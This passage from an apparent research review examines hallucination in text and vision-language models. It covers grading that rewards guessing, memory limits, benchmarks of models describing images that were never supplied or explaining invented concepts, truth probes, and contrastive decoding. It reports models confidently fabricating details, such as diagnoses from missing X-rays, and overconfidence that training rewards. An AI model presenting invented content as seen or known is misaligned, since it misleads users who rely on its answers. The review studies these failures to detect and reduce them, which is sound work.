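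In a summary for OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare two models on SimpleQA's factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The table shows what each model would score per 100 questions under different penalties, calculated from these figures.

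| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 50% | 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 75% | 3 | −201 | −56 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model with almost three times as many of them scores higher. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, both models would score lower than one that always abstained, although neither was told about a penalty.

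Under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining provably never has the best expected score. It is plausible, but not proved, that finished models still guess because this grading influences how developers choose and train them. A developer can train a model to abstain much more often even while most benchmarks give no credit for it, as GPT-5-thinking-mini shows.

### A limit on memory

Guo and Li (2026) show in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that a model with limited memory cannot avoid inventing birthdays just by treating everything absent from its training text as unknown. In their setting, a model memorises a set of random facts and then rates its confidence, from 0 to 1, that a given statement is one of them. Every statement outside the set counts as false, so the model never has to guess about something it hasn't seen.

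When facts are rare among plausible statements, the minimum memory per fact, in bits, is

$$\min\,D_{\text{KL}}(\mu_K\,\|\,\mu_N)$$

where $\mu_K$ is the distribution of the model's confidence on facts and $\mu_N$ its distribution on non-facts, and the minimum covers all distributions that keep the errors within a given limit. If the model is fully confident about every fact and also about a share $\varepsilon$ of the non-facts, this comes to $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$.

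Suppose a million of the ten billion possible phone numbers are in use. With ten bits of memory per number in use, $\varepsilon$ is 1/1,024, so the model would be fully confident about nearly ten million numbers that nobody has. Each additional bit per number would halve this total.

One can picture the model storing a short fingerprint of each number. It then gives any unused number with a matching fingerprint the same high confidence as a real one. Guo and Li prove that, under the logarithmic loss common in training, a model with limited memory does best by giving every fact high confidence and every non-fact either the same confidence or none. They observed this tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in language models fine-tuned on made-up identifiers and real book numbers.

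This result adds to the theory of Kalai and colleagues because it doesn't depend on calibration or on questions about unseen facts. It also limits abstention, because a model that answers only above some level of confidence cannot separate a false statement from a fact with the same confidence. To fabricate less, the model must either have more memory or withhold more of the facts it has stored. But the setting is idealised, and nobody knows how much of a real model's memory is available for birthdays, so the theorem doesn't predict how often a particular model will fabricate.

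### Does the theory apply to a car in plain view?

The table shows which steps still hold when the evidence is in the input. The last column is an inference from the theorems' assumptions, and neither paper tests it on images.

| Step | What the researchers prove | An object in plain view |
|---|---|---|
| Writing is at least as hard as labelling | Holds for any prompts and any true training text | Holds, but sets a floor only if the model can't tell true captions from false ones |
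| Facts that appear once set a floor | Holds for arbitrary facts and calibrated models | Does not apply, because the picture determines the answer |
| Limited memory forces confident errors | Holds for random facts stored in memory | Does not apply, because the picture supplies the information |
| Right-or-wrong grading rewards guesses | An abstention never has the best expected score | Holds for graded questions, but not for free captions |

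Kalai and colleagues allow the training data to include images, so their first inequality also covers captions. Whether it predicts caption errors depends on how well the model can label captions as true or false. If a VLM can almost always tell that "a car stands behind the dog" is false of a photograph, its labelling error is close to zero, and so is the minimum error rate the inequality predicts.

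For yes/no questions like those in POPE, the first inequality is empty because each question has one valid and one wrong answer, so the fraction equals one. Kalai and colleagues have a separate result for multiple-choice questions with $C$ options:

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\Big(1-\frac1C\Big)\,\text{opt}$$

Here $\text{opt}$ is the lowest labelling error that any model of the given kind can reach. With two options, the error rate is at least $\text{opt}$. The paper's example is an older type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", its prediction depends only on "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If "She lost it" and "He lost it" are equally common beginnings, the model is wrong at least half the time.

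A VLM would be in the same position if its encoder produced identical visual tokens for a photograph with a car and one without. The probing experiments suggest that this is uncommon for familiar objects, since the activations usually still showed whether an object was there.

The minimum error rate set by facts that appear only once in the training data doesn't carry over to images for a more basic reason, which Kalai and colleagues illustrate with pets. An algorithm given millions of labelled photographs can learn to tell cats from dogs, because cats have features in common. If the labels were the pets' birthdays, it would keep making errors however advanced it was. Recognising a car in a photograph is like recognising a cat, because the model can learn from thousands of other cars.

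Some questions about photographs, however, also depend on arbitrary facts. Robin Williams's birthplace is as arbitrary when the question shows his face as when it gives his name. The link between a face and a name is arbitrary too, so both the floor and the memory limit could explain some failures to recognise people.

Guo and Li note that outside information, such as retrieved documents, removes the memory limit. A photograph is also outside information, so the theorem doesn't explain why a model would invent a car. The proof doesn't cover the stored expectation that tables come with chairs, because that is a regular pattern rather than a random fact, though the theorem may still be relevant to it.

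### The same scoring rule for a chair and a birthday

The argument about grading applies whether the correct answer depends on an image or on facts about the world. In the photograph of a dark room with a table, the odds are 2 to 1 that there is a chair. Under right-or-wrong grading, answering "yes" has an expected score of 2/3, while "I can't tell" scores 0. With a confidence threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the expected score for "yes" is 2/3 − 3 × 1/3, or −1/3, and the model should abstain.

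The same calculation also shows a difference between the two errors. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a one-point penalty for wrong answers gives it a strongly negative expected score. In the dark room, "yes" still has a positive expected score with that penalty. A scoring rule that would stop a model from inventing birthdays may therefore not stop it from naming plausible objects, because those guesses are usually right.

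Free captions fit the argument less well. A caption loses no marks for omitting a car that isn't in the image, and a model can lower its CHAIR$_s$ hallucination score by writing less. Grading could still contribute to hallucination if developers reward detailed descriptions, but that incentive would differ from right-or-wrong marking.

Some visual errors also don't look like uncertain guesses. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests models on pictures that lack an essential part, and the models must say whether that part is visible. Qwen 3.5 Flash and GLM 4.6V often answered "Clearly Visible", and tools for cropping or adjusting contrast barely helped the models that could use them. However, a confident answer doesn't prove that the model's internal probability was high, since training that rewards guesses could also teach a model to phrase them confidently.

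### Questions about images that aren't there

A simpler test of guessing is to ask about an image without supplying one. The right response is always to abstain, and a model doesn't need good vision to detect that the image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 such questions in 20 categories, for example "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They counted a response as a "mirage" if it described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that there was no image.

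The commercial models in the study, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmark tests, most models did it 90–100% of the time. The models made up details such as number plates and expiry dates. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from missing medical images, it named diseases much more often than it reported nothing wrong, and heart attacks and melanoma were among its most common diagnoses.

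Without images, four models also kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks. This figure overstates the effect because some correct answers come from chance. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images (47.9%) and 76.0% with them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. The questions had four options, so random answers would have matched 33% of its accuracy with images. GPT-5.1 kept about 45% of its accuracy above chance.

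The questions themselves contain a lot of information. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a held-out test, it outperformed the large commercial models and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show why training may do little to discourage this. Under the usual training loss, the best model that ignores the image is worse than the best model that uses it by exactly

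$$L_{\text{ignores image}}-L_{\text{uses image}}=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

The right-hand side is the information that the image $V$ provides about the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known. Suppose a picture always settles whether there is a chair at a table. If the answer is "yes" for half of the pictures, a model that ignores them loses one bit of information per question. If it is "yes" for 99 out of 100, the model loses only 0.08 bits, so training only slightly favors a model that uses the image. The equation is proved, but it doesn't establish that real models end up ignoring images. In Ahmed and colleagues' collection, having the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points across ten domains.

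Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked for its best guess. It was less accurate than without that instruction on all three benchmarks they tried, and on MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. This counts against the idea that the answers it gives without the instruction are ordinary guesses, because a model that had detected the missing image and picked the likeliest answer should do equally well when told to guess. The researchers infer that a model that answers as though it had an image draws on patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when it guesses openly. But the instruction may also have made the model more cautious or changed how it reasoned, and they made this comparison with only one model.

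### Does the habit change together with factual errors?

OpenAI has run a similar test on several models, using questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, with the charts removed. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports the results for o3 and GPT-5, and *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports those for the next two models. The later test separates prompts with strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", from more lenient ones.

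| Model | Answered without the image |
|---|---|
| o3 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5, with thinking | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% (strict), 34.1% (lenient) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% (strict), 54% (lenient) |

The first two figures may not be fully comparable with the others because OpenAI modified the test. Even so, the rate can fall or rise sharply from one model to the next, so it doesn't depend only on a model's visual ability.

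OpenAI suggests that reasoning models may learn to be overconfident because overconfidence earns a high reward in training, much as Kalai and colleagues argue for text. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI partly blames a conflict between following instructions and abstaining, since a model told to output only an integer can't report that a chart is missing. This conflict explains the high rate with strict prompts, but GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 with lenient prompts.

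If one general tendency to guess caused both errors, they should rise and fall together. Both fell from o3 to GPT-5, which answered fewer questions about missing images and had about 80% fewer responses with a factual error. But GPT-5.2 answered more questions about missing images than GPT-5.1, while OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 made no more factual errors than its predecessors, and perhaps slightly fewer. Developers can evidently change one habit without changing the other in the same direction, although the factual test used typical ChatGPT prompts rather than questions with no answer.

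Open models also differ in how often they refuse to answer, and the rate can depend on the type of question. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) tested models on 1,300 questions about several views of a scene, both with and without the images. Without them, Qwen3-VL (32 billion parameters), InternVL3.5 (38 billion) and LLaVA-OneVision-2 (8 billion) never refused. Gemma 4 (31 billion) refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 counting questions. The images were missing in both cases, so the difference must come from the questions. Perhaps a number is an easy answer to produce, as a country is when a text model is asked where a non-existent landmark is.

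### One failure or two?

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model may answer without an image. With "textual biases", the model infers the answer from the wording of the question. With "spurious images", it forms false visual content internally and answers as though that content came from a real image. The difference matters for a comparison with text models because the first process could rely entirely on the backbone's language prior, whereas false visual content would be specific to a VLM.

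To look for these processes, the researchers asked models several paraphrases of questions from existing benchmarks, with and without the image. If a model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled its response to the version with the image mirage-like. If, when the image was missing, the model said it couldn't answer, they labelled that response normal when the image was present. They then paired mirage-like and normal responses to paraphrases of the same question about the same image, and trained probes to tell them apart.

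For Qwen3-VL-32B, a simple probe was right 72% of the time on radiology questions and 57–58% on two other benchmarks, where chance is 50%. A probe that used the difference between the two responses in a pair was right 96% of the time on radiology and 76–79% on the others. Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that the stronger signal on radiology comes from spurious images, because those questions contain few clues to the answer.

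They present this as a hypothesis and leave causal tests to later work. The labels are also uncertain. If the model calls a normal chest X-ray normal both with and without the image, its response counts as mirage-like even if it used the image properly. The researchers found no signal in the vision encoder or the connector, but for the pairs this was inevitable, because both responses came from the same image and these components process it before the question has any effect. The experiment shows that the backbone's activations differ between the two kinds of response, but it does not yet show that there are two kinds of mirage.

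### Concepts that don't exist

The nearest equivalent for a text model is a question about a made-up concept. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) combined pieces of real concepts into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "pericline circuit" and "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of over two trillion tokens of text. They asked 21 text models whether a concept exists or asked for a detail about it, such as its meaning or where it was discovered. They counted any response other than an abstention as a hallucination.

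The table gives the percentage of such responses for invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | Question about a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 15.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 72.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.2 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.8 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.9 | 50.9 | 21.5 |

Most models rarely said that an invented term existed, but they were much more likely to explain it when the question assumed it did. Larger models weren't reliably better, as Qwen3 32B did worse than the 14B version. More reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B less likely to explain invented terms, though it still did so often.

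The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so part of their success comes from general caution. This fits research that found a switch between answering and abstaining inside text models. Pushing a model towards refusal also makes it refuse questions it could answer.

Jung and Gonen propose using invented concepts as a stand-in for rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, abstention rates for invented and rare concepts correlated at 0.755, compared with 0.322 for invented and common concepts. Correlated rates can still differ, and Fan and colleagues found that models declined questions about invented items more often than questions about obscure real ones.

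Questions that take something for granted have this effect with images too. In HalluScope, all five VLMs did worse when asked about the logo on a baseball cap that wasn't in the image than when asked whether there was a cap. The question about the fracture in a missing X-ray also assumes that there is an X-ray. In all three tests, a model has to reject an assumption in the question before it can abstain, and results from direct questions suggest that it can often detect the problem when the wording doesn't hide it. This is the best evidence here for a shared cause, but it concerns questions with false assumptions, and a prompt such as "Describe this image" doesn't assume that there is a car.

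A missing image should be the easiest of these problems to detect because the input contains no visual tokens, whereas nothing in the words "Battle for Wagner" shows that the battle never happened. Yet models often fail to mention that the image is missing, perhaps because of a gap in their training. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the usual training data for VLMs pair every question with a suitable image, so the data contain no examples of how to respond without one. When they trained ten models to decline blank and mismatched images, the share of such inputs that produced a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

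## Do internal signs of truthfulness carry over from text to images?

Probes can detect signs of error in the activations of both text models and VLMs. If both kinds of error produce the same signs, a probe trained only on false statements in text should also flag an invented car in a caption. Similarly, if strengthening certain attention heads makes a text model more accurate, and strengthening the same heads makes a VLM invent fewer objects, the two tasks use at least some of the same components.

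A probe's failure to transfer from text to images is harder to interpret than a success. A linear probe classifies an activation vector $x$ by the sign of $\theta\cdot x$, where $\theta$ is a learned direction. The same head could carry information about truth in both tasks but along different directions. A probe trained on text would then fail on images, although a new probe trained on images at the same head would succeed. The claim that the two tasks share heads is therefore weaker than the claim that they share a direction, and the best evidence so far is about heads.

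### Heads that a VLM inherits

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, looked for such heads in text models and in the VLMs built on them. One of their text examples has a passage about Hesk Fell, a hill in the English Lake District, and asks which national park contains a mountain visible from it. A right or wrong answer follows, in this case the wrong one, the Yorkshire Dales. For each attention head, the researchers trained a probe on the head's output at the last token of the answer:

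$$p(\text{truthful})=\sigma(\theta\cdot x)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The head's Truth Score is the share of held-out answers that its probe classifies correctly, so 50% is chance. For a VLM, a photograph can replace the passage, with a question such as whether a man is wearing socks. In both versions the answer has to match the input, so the standard of truth stays the same when the modality changes.

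On matched data, the Truth Scores of attention heads in Vicuna and Qwen2.5 correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98 with those in the VLMs built from them, two for each text model. In a harder test, Vicuna was scored on text and its two VLMs, both LLaVA models, on different datasets with photographs. Vicuna's scores still correlated with theirs at 0.51 to 0.64, but with those of Mistral, an unrelated text model, at only 0.04 to 0.08.

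The high figures on matched data are less surprising given that, in two of the three set-ups, the VLM processed the same text questions as its backbone, with no image or a black one. Training on images had barely changed the heads' weights, so nearly identical heads were processing identical text. The third matched set-up and the tests across datasets used real photographs, so they are better evidence that the heads useful for checking an answer against a passage also help check one against a picture.

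Even these heads may score well on both tasks only because they carry more information of every kind. Scoring them on something unrelated to truth, such as whether the answer mentions a person, would test this. If those scores correlated just as strongly, the inheritance wouldn't be specific to truthfulness. The probes may also identify some wrong answers by shallow cues such as length. The wrong answer about Hesk Fell is a full sentence, while the right answer in another example is just a name.

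Unrelated models may still have such heads despite the low correlation with Mistral, because heads within a layer have no natural order. The fifth head in one model need not do the same job as the fifth head in another. When Choi and colleagues rotated Vicuna's probe directions to match Mistral's as closely as possible and used the rotated probes to score Mistral's heads, the correlation with Mistral's own scores rose from 0.10 to 0.31. They conclude that unrelated models share part of the signal but encode it differently.

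### Strengthening the inherited heads

To test whether these heads affect the output, the researchers multiplied each head's output by a gate, a method they call TruthProbe:

$$g=1+\lambda\,(S-\bar S)$$

where $S$ is the head's Truth Score, $\bar S$ is the average score in its layer and $\lambda$ sets the strength. For LLaVA-1.5's captions, $\lambda$ was 7.5. If a head's probe is 4 percentage points more accurate than the layer's average, the gate multiplies the head's output by 1 + 7.5 × 0.04, or 1.3. For a head 4 points below average, the factor is 0.7.

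The table shows how four VLMs' results change with gates based on scores from their text backbones. The caption results come from 500 photographs. The last column gives the share of absent objects that a model classified as present, calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Model | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of object mentions | POPE accuracy | Absent objects accepted on POPE (calculated) |
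|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.0% → 17.4% | 7.0% → 5.4% | 86.9% → 86.7% | 5.3% → 6.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 13.4% → 11.2% | 6.9% → 4.9% | 87.7% → 88.3% | 3.4% → 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.2% → 12.2% | 6.1% → 5.6% | 87.6% → 88.1% | 3.0% → 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 11.4% → 10.8% | 5.3% → 5.9% | 85.1% → 87.3% | 4.8% → 3.1% |

LLaVA-1.5's captions improved, and both caption measures fell by about a quarter, which suggests that the model did not just name fewer things. Scores from the text backbone even worked better than LLaVA-1.5's own scores, which reduced the share of captions with an invented object only to 21.6%.

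The evidence from the Qwen models is weaker. For Qwen2.5-VL, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 13.2% to 12.2%, a difference of five captions, and an appendix gives 13.0% and 13.2% for what appears to be the same comparison. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of object mentions that were invented rose. For the newer Qwen3-VL, that share fell slightly, but the share of captions with an invented object rose from 9.4% to 9.8%.

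On POPE, accuracy barely changed in three of the four models, and those three said "yes" to more absent objects than before, though Choi and colleagues also count these results as a reduction in hallucination. On a second set of POPE questions, all four models said "yes" to more absent objects, with LLaVA-1.5's rate rising from 15.2% to 18.7%. The gates mostly made the models more inclined to answer "yes", which helped them with objects that were present.

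As a control, the researchers replaced the gates with random ones between 0 and 2, which lowered POPE accuracy slightly in both LLaVA models. But the real gates for these questions ranged only from 1 to 1.2 or 1.3, so the random gates disturbed the models much more. Shuffling the real gates among the heads would have been a fairer test of whether the choice of heads matters.

The heads don't seem to help with factual fabrication. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, supplies no passage, so the model has to answer from memory. When the researchers strengthened heads in a Llama 2 chat model, its truthfulness rating went from 56.4% to 56.9% using Truth Scores from its base model, and to 55.4% using its own. This fits what the Truth Score measures, which is how well a head's output reflects whether an answer matches its context. The study therefore links object hallucination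 more closely to misreporting a supplied passage than to getting a fact wrong from memory.

Even the improvement on text with a passage was uneven. The HaluEval benchmark tests whether a model can tell right answers from hallucinated ones, and guessing would give 50% accuracy. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 27.7% to 35.0%, while Vicuna's fell from 38.9% to 38.5%.

### How far does a truth probe travel within text?

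Probes trained on one kind of text question often fail on another, which makes it less likely that they would work on photographs. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was right, using seven sets of questions. They compared the probes' directions by their cosine:

$$\cos(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\frac{\theta_1\cdot\theta_2}{\|\theta_1\|\,\|\theta_2\|}$$

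Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Most probes did much worse on other tasks than on their own. Probes trained on six tasks at once did not work well on the seventh.

Azizian and colleagues call these directions nearly orthogonal, which is an overstatement for some pairs. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of their main model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Probes for three sets of general-knowledge questions also worked on one another's questions, while those for biology and arithmetic did not carry over to other sets. Recall of general facts may therefore have a common signal, even if there is no universal one.

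*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports how a probe trained on TruthfulQA, where the model relies on memory, performed on HaluEval, where the model is given a passage. The probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.18 to 0.47, below the 0.5 expected by chance. A probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99, and the cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.08.

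One would expect this result if factuality and faithfulness errors left different traces. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) likewise argues that detectors should distinguish errors that contradict the input from those caused by gaps in knowledge. But the two benchmarks also differ in format. TruthfulQA contrasts misconceptions with correct answers, while HaluEval combines a question, a passage and an answer, so the result can't be attributed to their different standards of truth alone.

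A score far below chance suggests that a probe has learned a cue that predicts the opposite label in the new data. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found an example in Llama 3.1 8B, described in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. From layer 4, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But in layers 4 to 10, they misclassified nearly every negated statement, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds well.

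The signal also appeared in later layers for arithmetic and counting cities than for simple facts, so a test on images that used only one layer could miss a signal present in another. Checking a caption may resemble counting more than recall, since the model has to compare a word with evidence instead of retrieving a fact. Telling the model to judge correctness changed the probes' directions as well.

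*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared published truth probes with classifiers that saw only the wording of the statements. The probes transferred to new text datasets substantially better than the classifiers did, so they had learned more than surface patterns. Transfer was still poor in some cases. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger than another were right about "smaller than" statements 7% of the time in Llama-2-13B and 55% in Llama-2-70B (chance is 50%).

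It is also unclear whether more varied training solves the problem. Azizian and colleagues found that it did not. In *The Confidence Manifold*, however, training on more than one dataset raised scores on two sets of questions by 23 to 42 percentage points in three instruction-tuned models.

### From one model to another

Two studies appear to disagree about whether detectors transfer between models. *TruthPrInt* (Duan, Kong et al., 2025) reports that different VLMs share "generic truthful directions", while *CHORD* (Deng, Fang et al., 2026) describes detectors for text models as highly specific to the model that supplied the training data.

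Duan and colleagues trained a small neural network on VLMs' activations just before they named an object, to predict whether the object was in the image. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of real objects, the detector caught nearly 20% of invented ones. A detector trained on one VLM's activations worked poorly when applied directly to another's, but much better after the researchers reduced each model's activations to their 64 main directions and aligned the two sets.

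Deng and colleagues also found that detectors trained on one model's raw activations did not transfer well to another model. Across five pairs of text models, the detectors had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52 on the model they weren't trained on, which is about chance. The AUROC rose to between 0.62 and 0.67 when the researchers built the detectors' input from the distances between the vectors of different tokens.

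The two results are compatible because each model has its own coordinates. In an idealised case, the second model's activations are a rotated copy of the first's, $h'=Rh$. A probe with direction $\theta$ then fails on the second model, but

$$(R\theta)\cdot h'=\theta\cdot h\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|h'_s-h'_t\|=\|h_s-h_t\|$$

The detector works again if researchers rotate its direction too, and rotation doesn't change the distances between tokens. Duan and colleagues aligned the coordinates, and Deng and colleagues relied on distances. Real models are not exact rotated copies, which would explain why transfer remains partial. Choi and colleagues got better results after rotating Vicuna's probes, which also fits this explanation.

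A text probe should transfer more easily from a backbone to the VLM built on it, because the VLM begins with the backbone's coordinates. If the probe failed there, different coordinates would be a less likely explanation. They could still contribute, since Duan and colleagues found poor transfer without alignment between MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, which both use versions of Vicuna as their backbone. But the photographs in that test also came from a different collection.

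### Do VLM detectors use the image?

A detector could also transfer for a shallow reason. VLMs tend to invent more objects later in a caption, so Chen and colleagues built a detector that uses only a word's position in the caption. Across six VLMs it had an average AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.81 for the best of five methods that use internal signals. In the two LLaVA-1.5 models, position did as well as nearly all of these methods, and dividing it by the caption's length made it better than all of them.

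The researchers tested whether the internal methods relied on the position of an object's name in the text by deleting the sentences before it, or by replacing them with uninformative text that kept the position nearly the same. In the larger LLaVA-1.5, two attention-based methods gave lower hallucination scores after the deletion, and position accounted for 93% and 98% of the decrease. Both methods worked almost as well when a blank grey image replaced the photograph. When the researchers asked the model to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first, hallucinations occurred earlier and both methods fell to near chance.

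In newer models, some internal methods clearly predict hallucination better than position in the caption does. The best scored 0.79 against 0.74 for position in Qwen3-VL, and 0.80 against 0.72 in Gemma 4. Combining methods also helped, so the signals contain more than positional information. Chen and colleagues did not test trained probes, which might depend on position more or less than these methods do. *HaloProbe* (2026), for instance, reports a detector that performs consistently across caption positions.

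*HALP* (2026) avoids the problem by probing a VLM before it writes anything. Probes on the question tokens had an average AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.71 for probes on the image tokens. In text models, activations before the first word also contain signs of whether the model will answer or abstain. But a probe on the question could partly learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, without detecting anything about the particular image.

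### Shared answers, separate signs of disagreement

Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, show that a signal a probe can detect need not influence the answer. They studied three omni models, which process sound as well as images and text. Each question came once with a recording and once with a matching image, followed by the same four options. The researchers split the activation $h$ at the point where the model answers into two parts:

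$$h=QQ^{\top}h+(I-QQ^{\top})h$$

The columns of $Q$ are three directions that a probe uses to predict which option the model will choose. The first term of the sum is therefore the part of the activation that indicates the model's choice, and the second term is the rest.

The same three directions revealed the model's choice for both sounds and images, with 94–99.7% accuracy in the final layer, so the two modalities share a representation of the answer. Signs that the model would answer differently for the sound and the image were mostly in the rest of the activation, where two directions captured most of them.

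Pushing activations along the answer directions changed 83–100% of answers at the greatest strength Cho and Park tried. Pushing along the disagreement directions had no more effect than pushing along random ones. Cho and Park could also create disagreement by changing the answer part for only one modality.

These models share a representation of which option they have chosen, not of whether it is correct, and they can agree on a wrong answer. The questions also compared sounds with images, not text with images.

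### A direct test

We found no published study that trains a detector on false facts in text and tests it on invented objects in images, or the reverse. *TruthLens* (2026) comes close. It starts from the finding that text models' activations carry signs of factual correctness and looks for similar signals in VLMs. But it trains its detector on real and invented objects, so it doesn't test whether a detector trained on text would work on images.

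A single VLM would be enough for a direct test because it can also process text without an image. Researchers would need three sets of short statements, half of them false:

- facts from memory, such as where Robin Williams was born;
- claims about a written description of a scene, such as "There is a car behind the dog";
- the same claims about a photograph of that scene.

They would train a probe on each set, at every layer, and test it on the other two. The statements should have similar lengths and wording, and "yes" and "no" should be correct equally often. A classifier that sees only the words would show how much the probes could gain from any remaining cues. For a probe trained on remembered facts, the share of the signal that carries over to photographs is

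$$T=\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{facts}\to\text{photographs}}-0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{photographs}\to\text{photographs}}-0.5}$$

If the probe for facts scores 0.70 on photographs and a probe trained on photographs scores 0.90, then $T$ is 0.2/0.4, or one half.

The written descriptions make a failure easier to interpret. If the probe for facts did as badly on descriptions as on photographs, but the probe for descriptions worked on photographs, the standard of truth would matter more than the modality. Results from Choi and colleagues and *The Confidence Manifold* make this outcome plausible. If each text probe worked on the other's statements but neither worked on photographs, modality would be the more likely barrier. Running the text statements through the original backbone as well would show whether a shared signal existed before the model learned to process images.

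Even if the text probe detects hallucinations in the VLM, its direction may not cause them, so the researchers would also need to push the VLM's activations along that direction while it writes captions. They should also try the opposite direction, since in one setting tested by Liu and colleagues, pushing along a probe's direction more than tripled hallucination, while pushing the opposite way reduced it. The researchers would also need to check that the VLM still names the real objects in the picture, because a push might reduce hallucination only by making the model say less.

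## Do the same remedies work for both errors?

If one remedy reduced both object hallucination and factual fabrication, that would be good evidence of a shared cause. Researchers have rarely tested a remedy on both errors, but most remedies for one have a counterpart for the other. The counterparts are most similar when the text model has evidence in its input, such as a document, just as a vision-language model has an image.

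### Subtracting what the model expects

Contrastive decoding changes how the system picks words and leaves the model's weights alone. For each word, the model runs once with the evidence and once with the evidence removed or degraded. The second run shows what the model would expect without good evidence, and the system subtracts some of that expectation:

$$z_{\text{new}}=(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{with}}-\alpha\,z_{\text{without}}$$

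Here $z$ is a word's score and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the subtraction. Suppose a photograph shows a dog in front of a bench, the caption so far is "Behind the dog there is a", and $\alpha$ is 1. The scores might be:

| Word | With the photograph | Without it | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| bench | 4.6 | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| llama | 2.5 | −1.0 | 6.0 |

Normal decoding favours "car". After the subtraction "bench" wins, because the photograph raised its score far more.

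The method can also penalise a correct word for being expected. If the photograph showed a car and no bench, "car" might have the same scores as before, and "llama" would outscore it 6.0 to 5.2. Many versions therefore discard any word whose probability in the normal run is less than a tenth of the top word's. "Llama" is only 8% as probable as "car", so this plausibility rule removes it.

In *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), Shi, Han and colleagues applied the same formula to documents and called the method context-aware decoding. In their example, LLaMA receives a document that lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answers that Argentina has won two. The method runs the model without the document to isolate this outdated answer, then subtracts it.

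The gains were large on questions where the document contradicted the model's memory. One test replaced the answer in each document with a random name, which the model then had to give. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA went from 9.6% to 37.7% correct. The largest FLAN-T5 model, which had trained on the original questions, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and got slightly worse on the unaltered documents (85.5% to 82.5%).

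These are gains in faithfulness. The replacement names are false, so a model that does better on this test is also more likely to repeat a document's mistakes. Context-aware decoding could therefore reduce faithfulness errors while increasing factuality errors.

Contrastive decoding can also spoil answers that were already right. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) describes a model that correctly dated the normalisation of relations between the United States and China to 1 January 1979. When given a passage that mentioned a major announcement in 1978, the model answered "1978", with or without contrastive decoding. In another case, the passage correctly named Michael Gambon as the second actor to play Dumbledore. The model answered correctly under normal decoding, but three contrastive methods changed the answer to Richard Harris. This resembles the earlier example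 of the car and the llama, because an answer that both runs favour gains little from the subtraction.

Tao and Agrawal's method chooses between the runs. If the two runs make similar predictions and the one without the document clearly favours one token, the system uses that run. Otherwise it uses the run with the document if that run favours one token, and subtracts only when neither condition holds. Subtraction affected only 1–2% of tokens, and leaving it out changed accuracy by at most one percentage point on four small sets of questions. Most of the benefit over context-aware decoding therefore came from choosing which run to use. On those sets, however, the method did only about as well as always using the run with the document.

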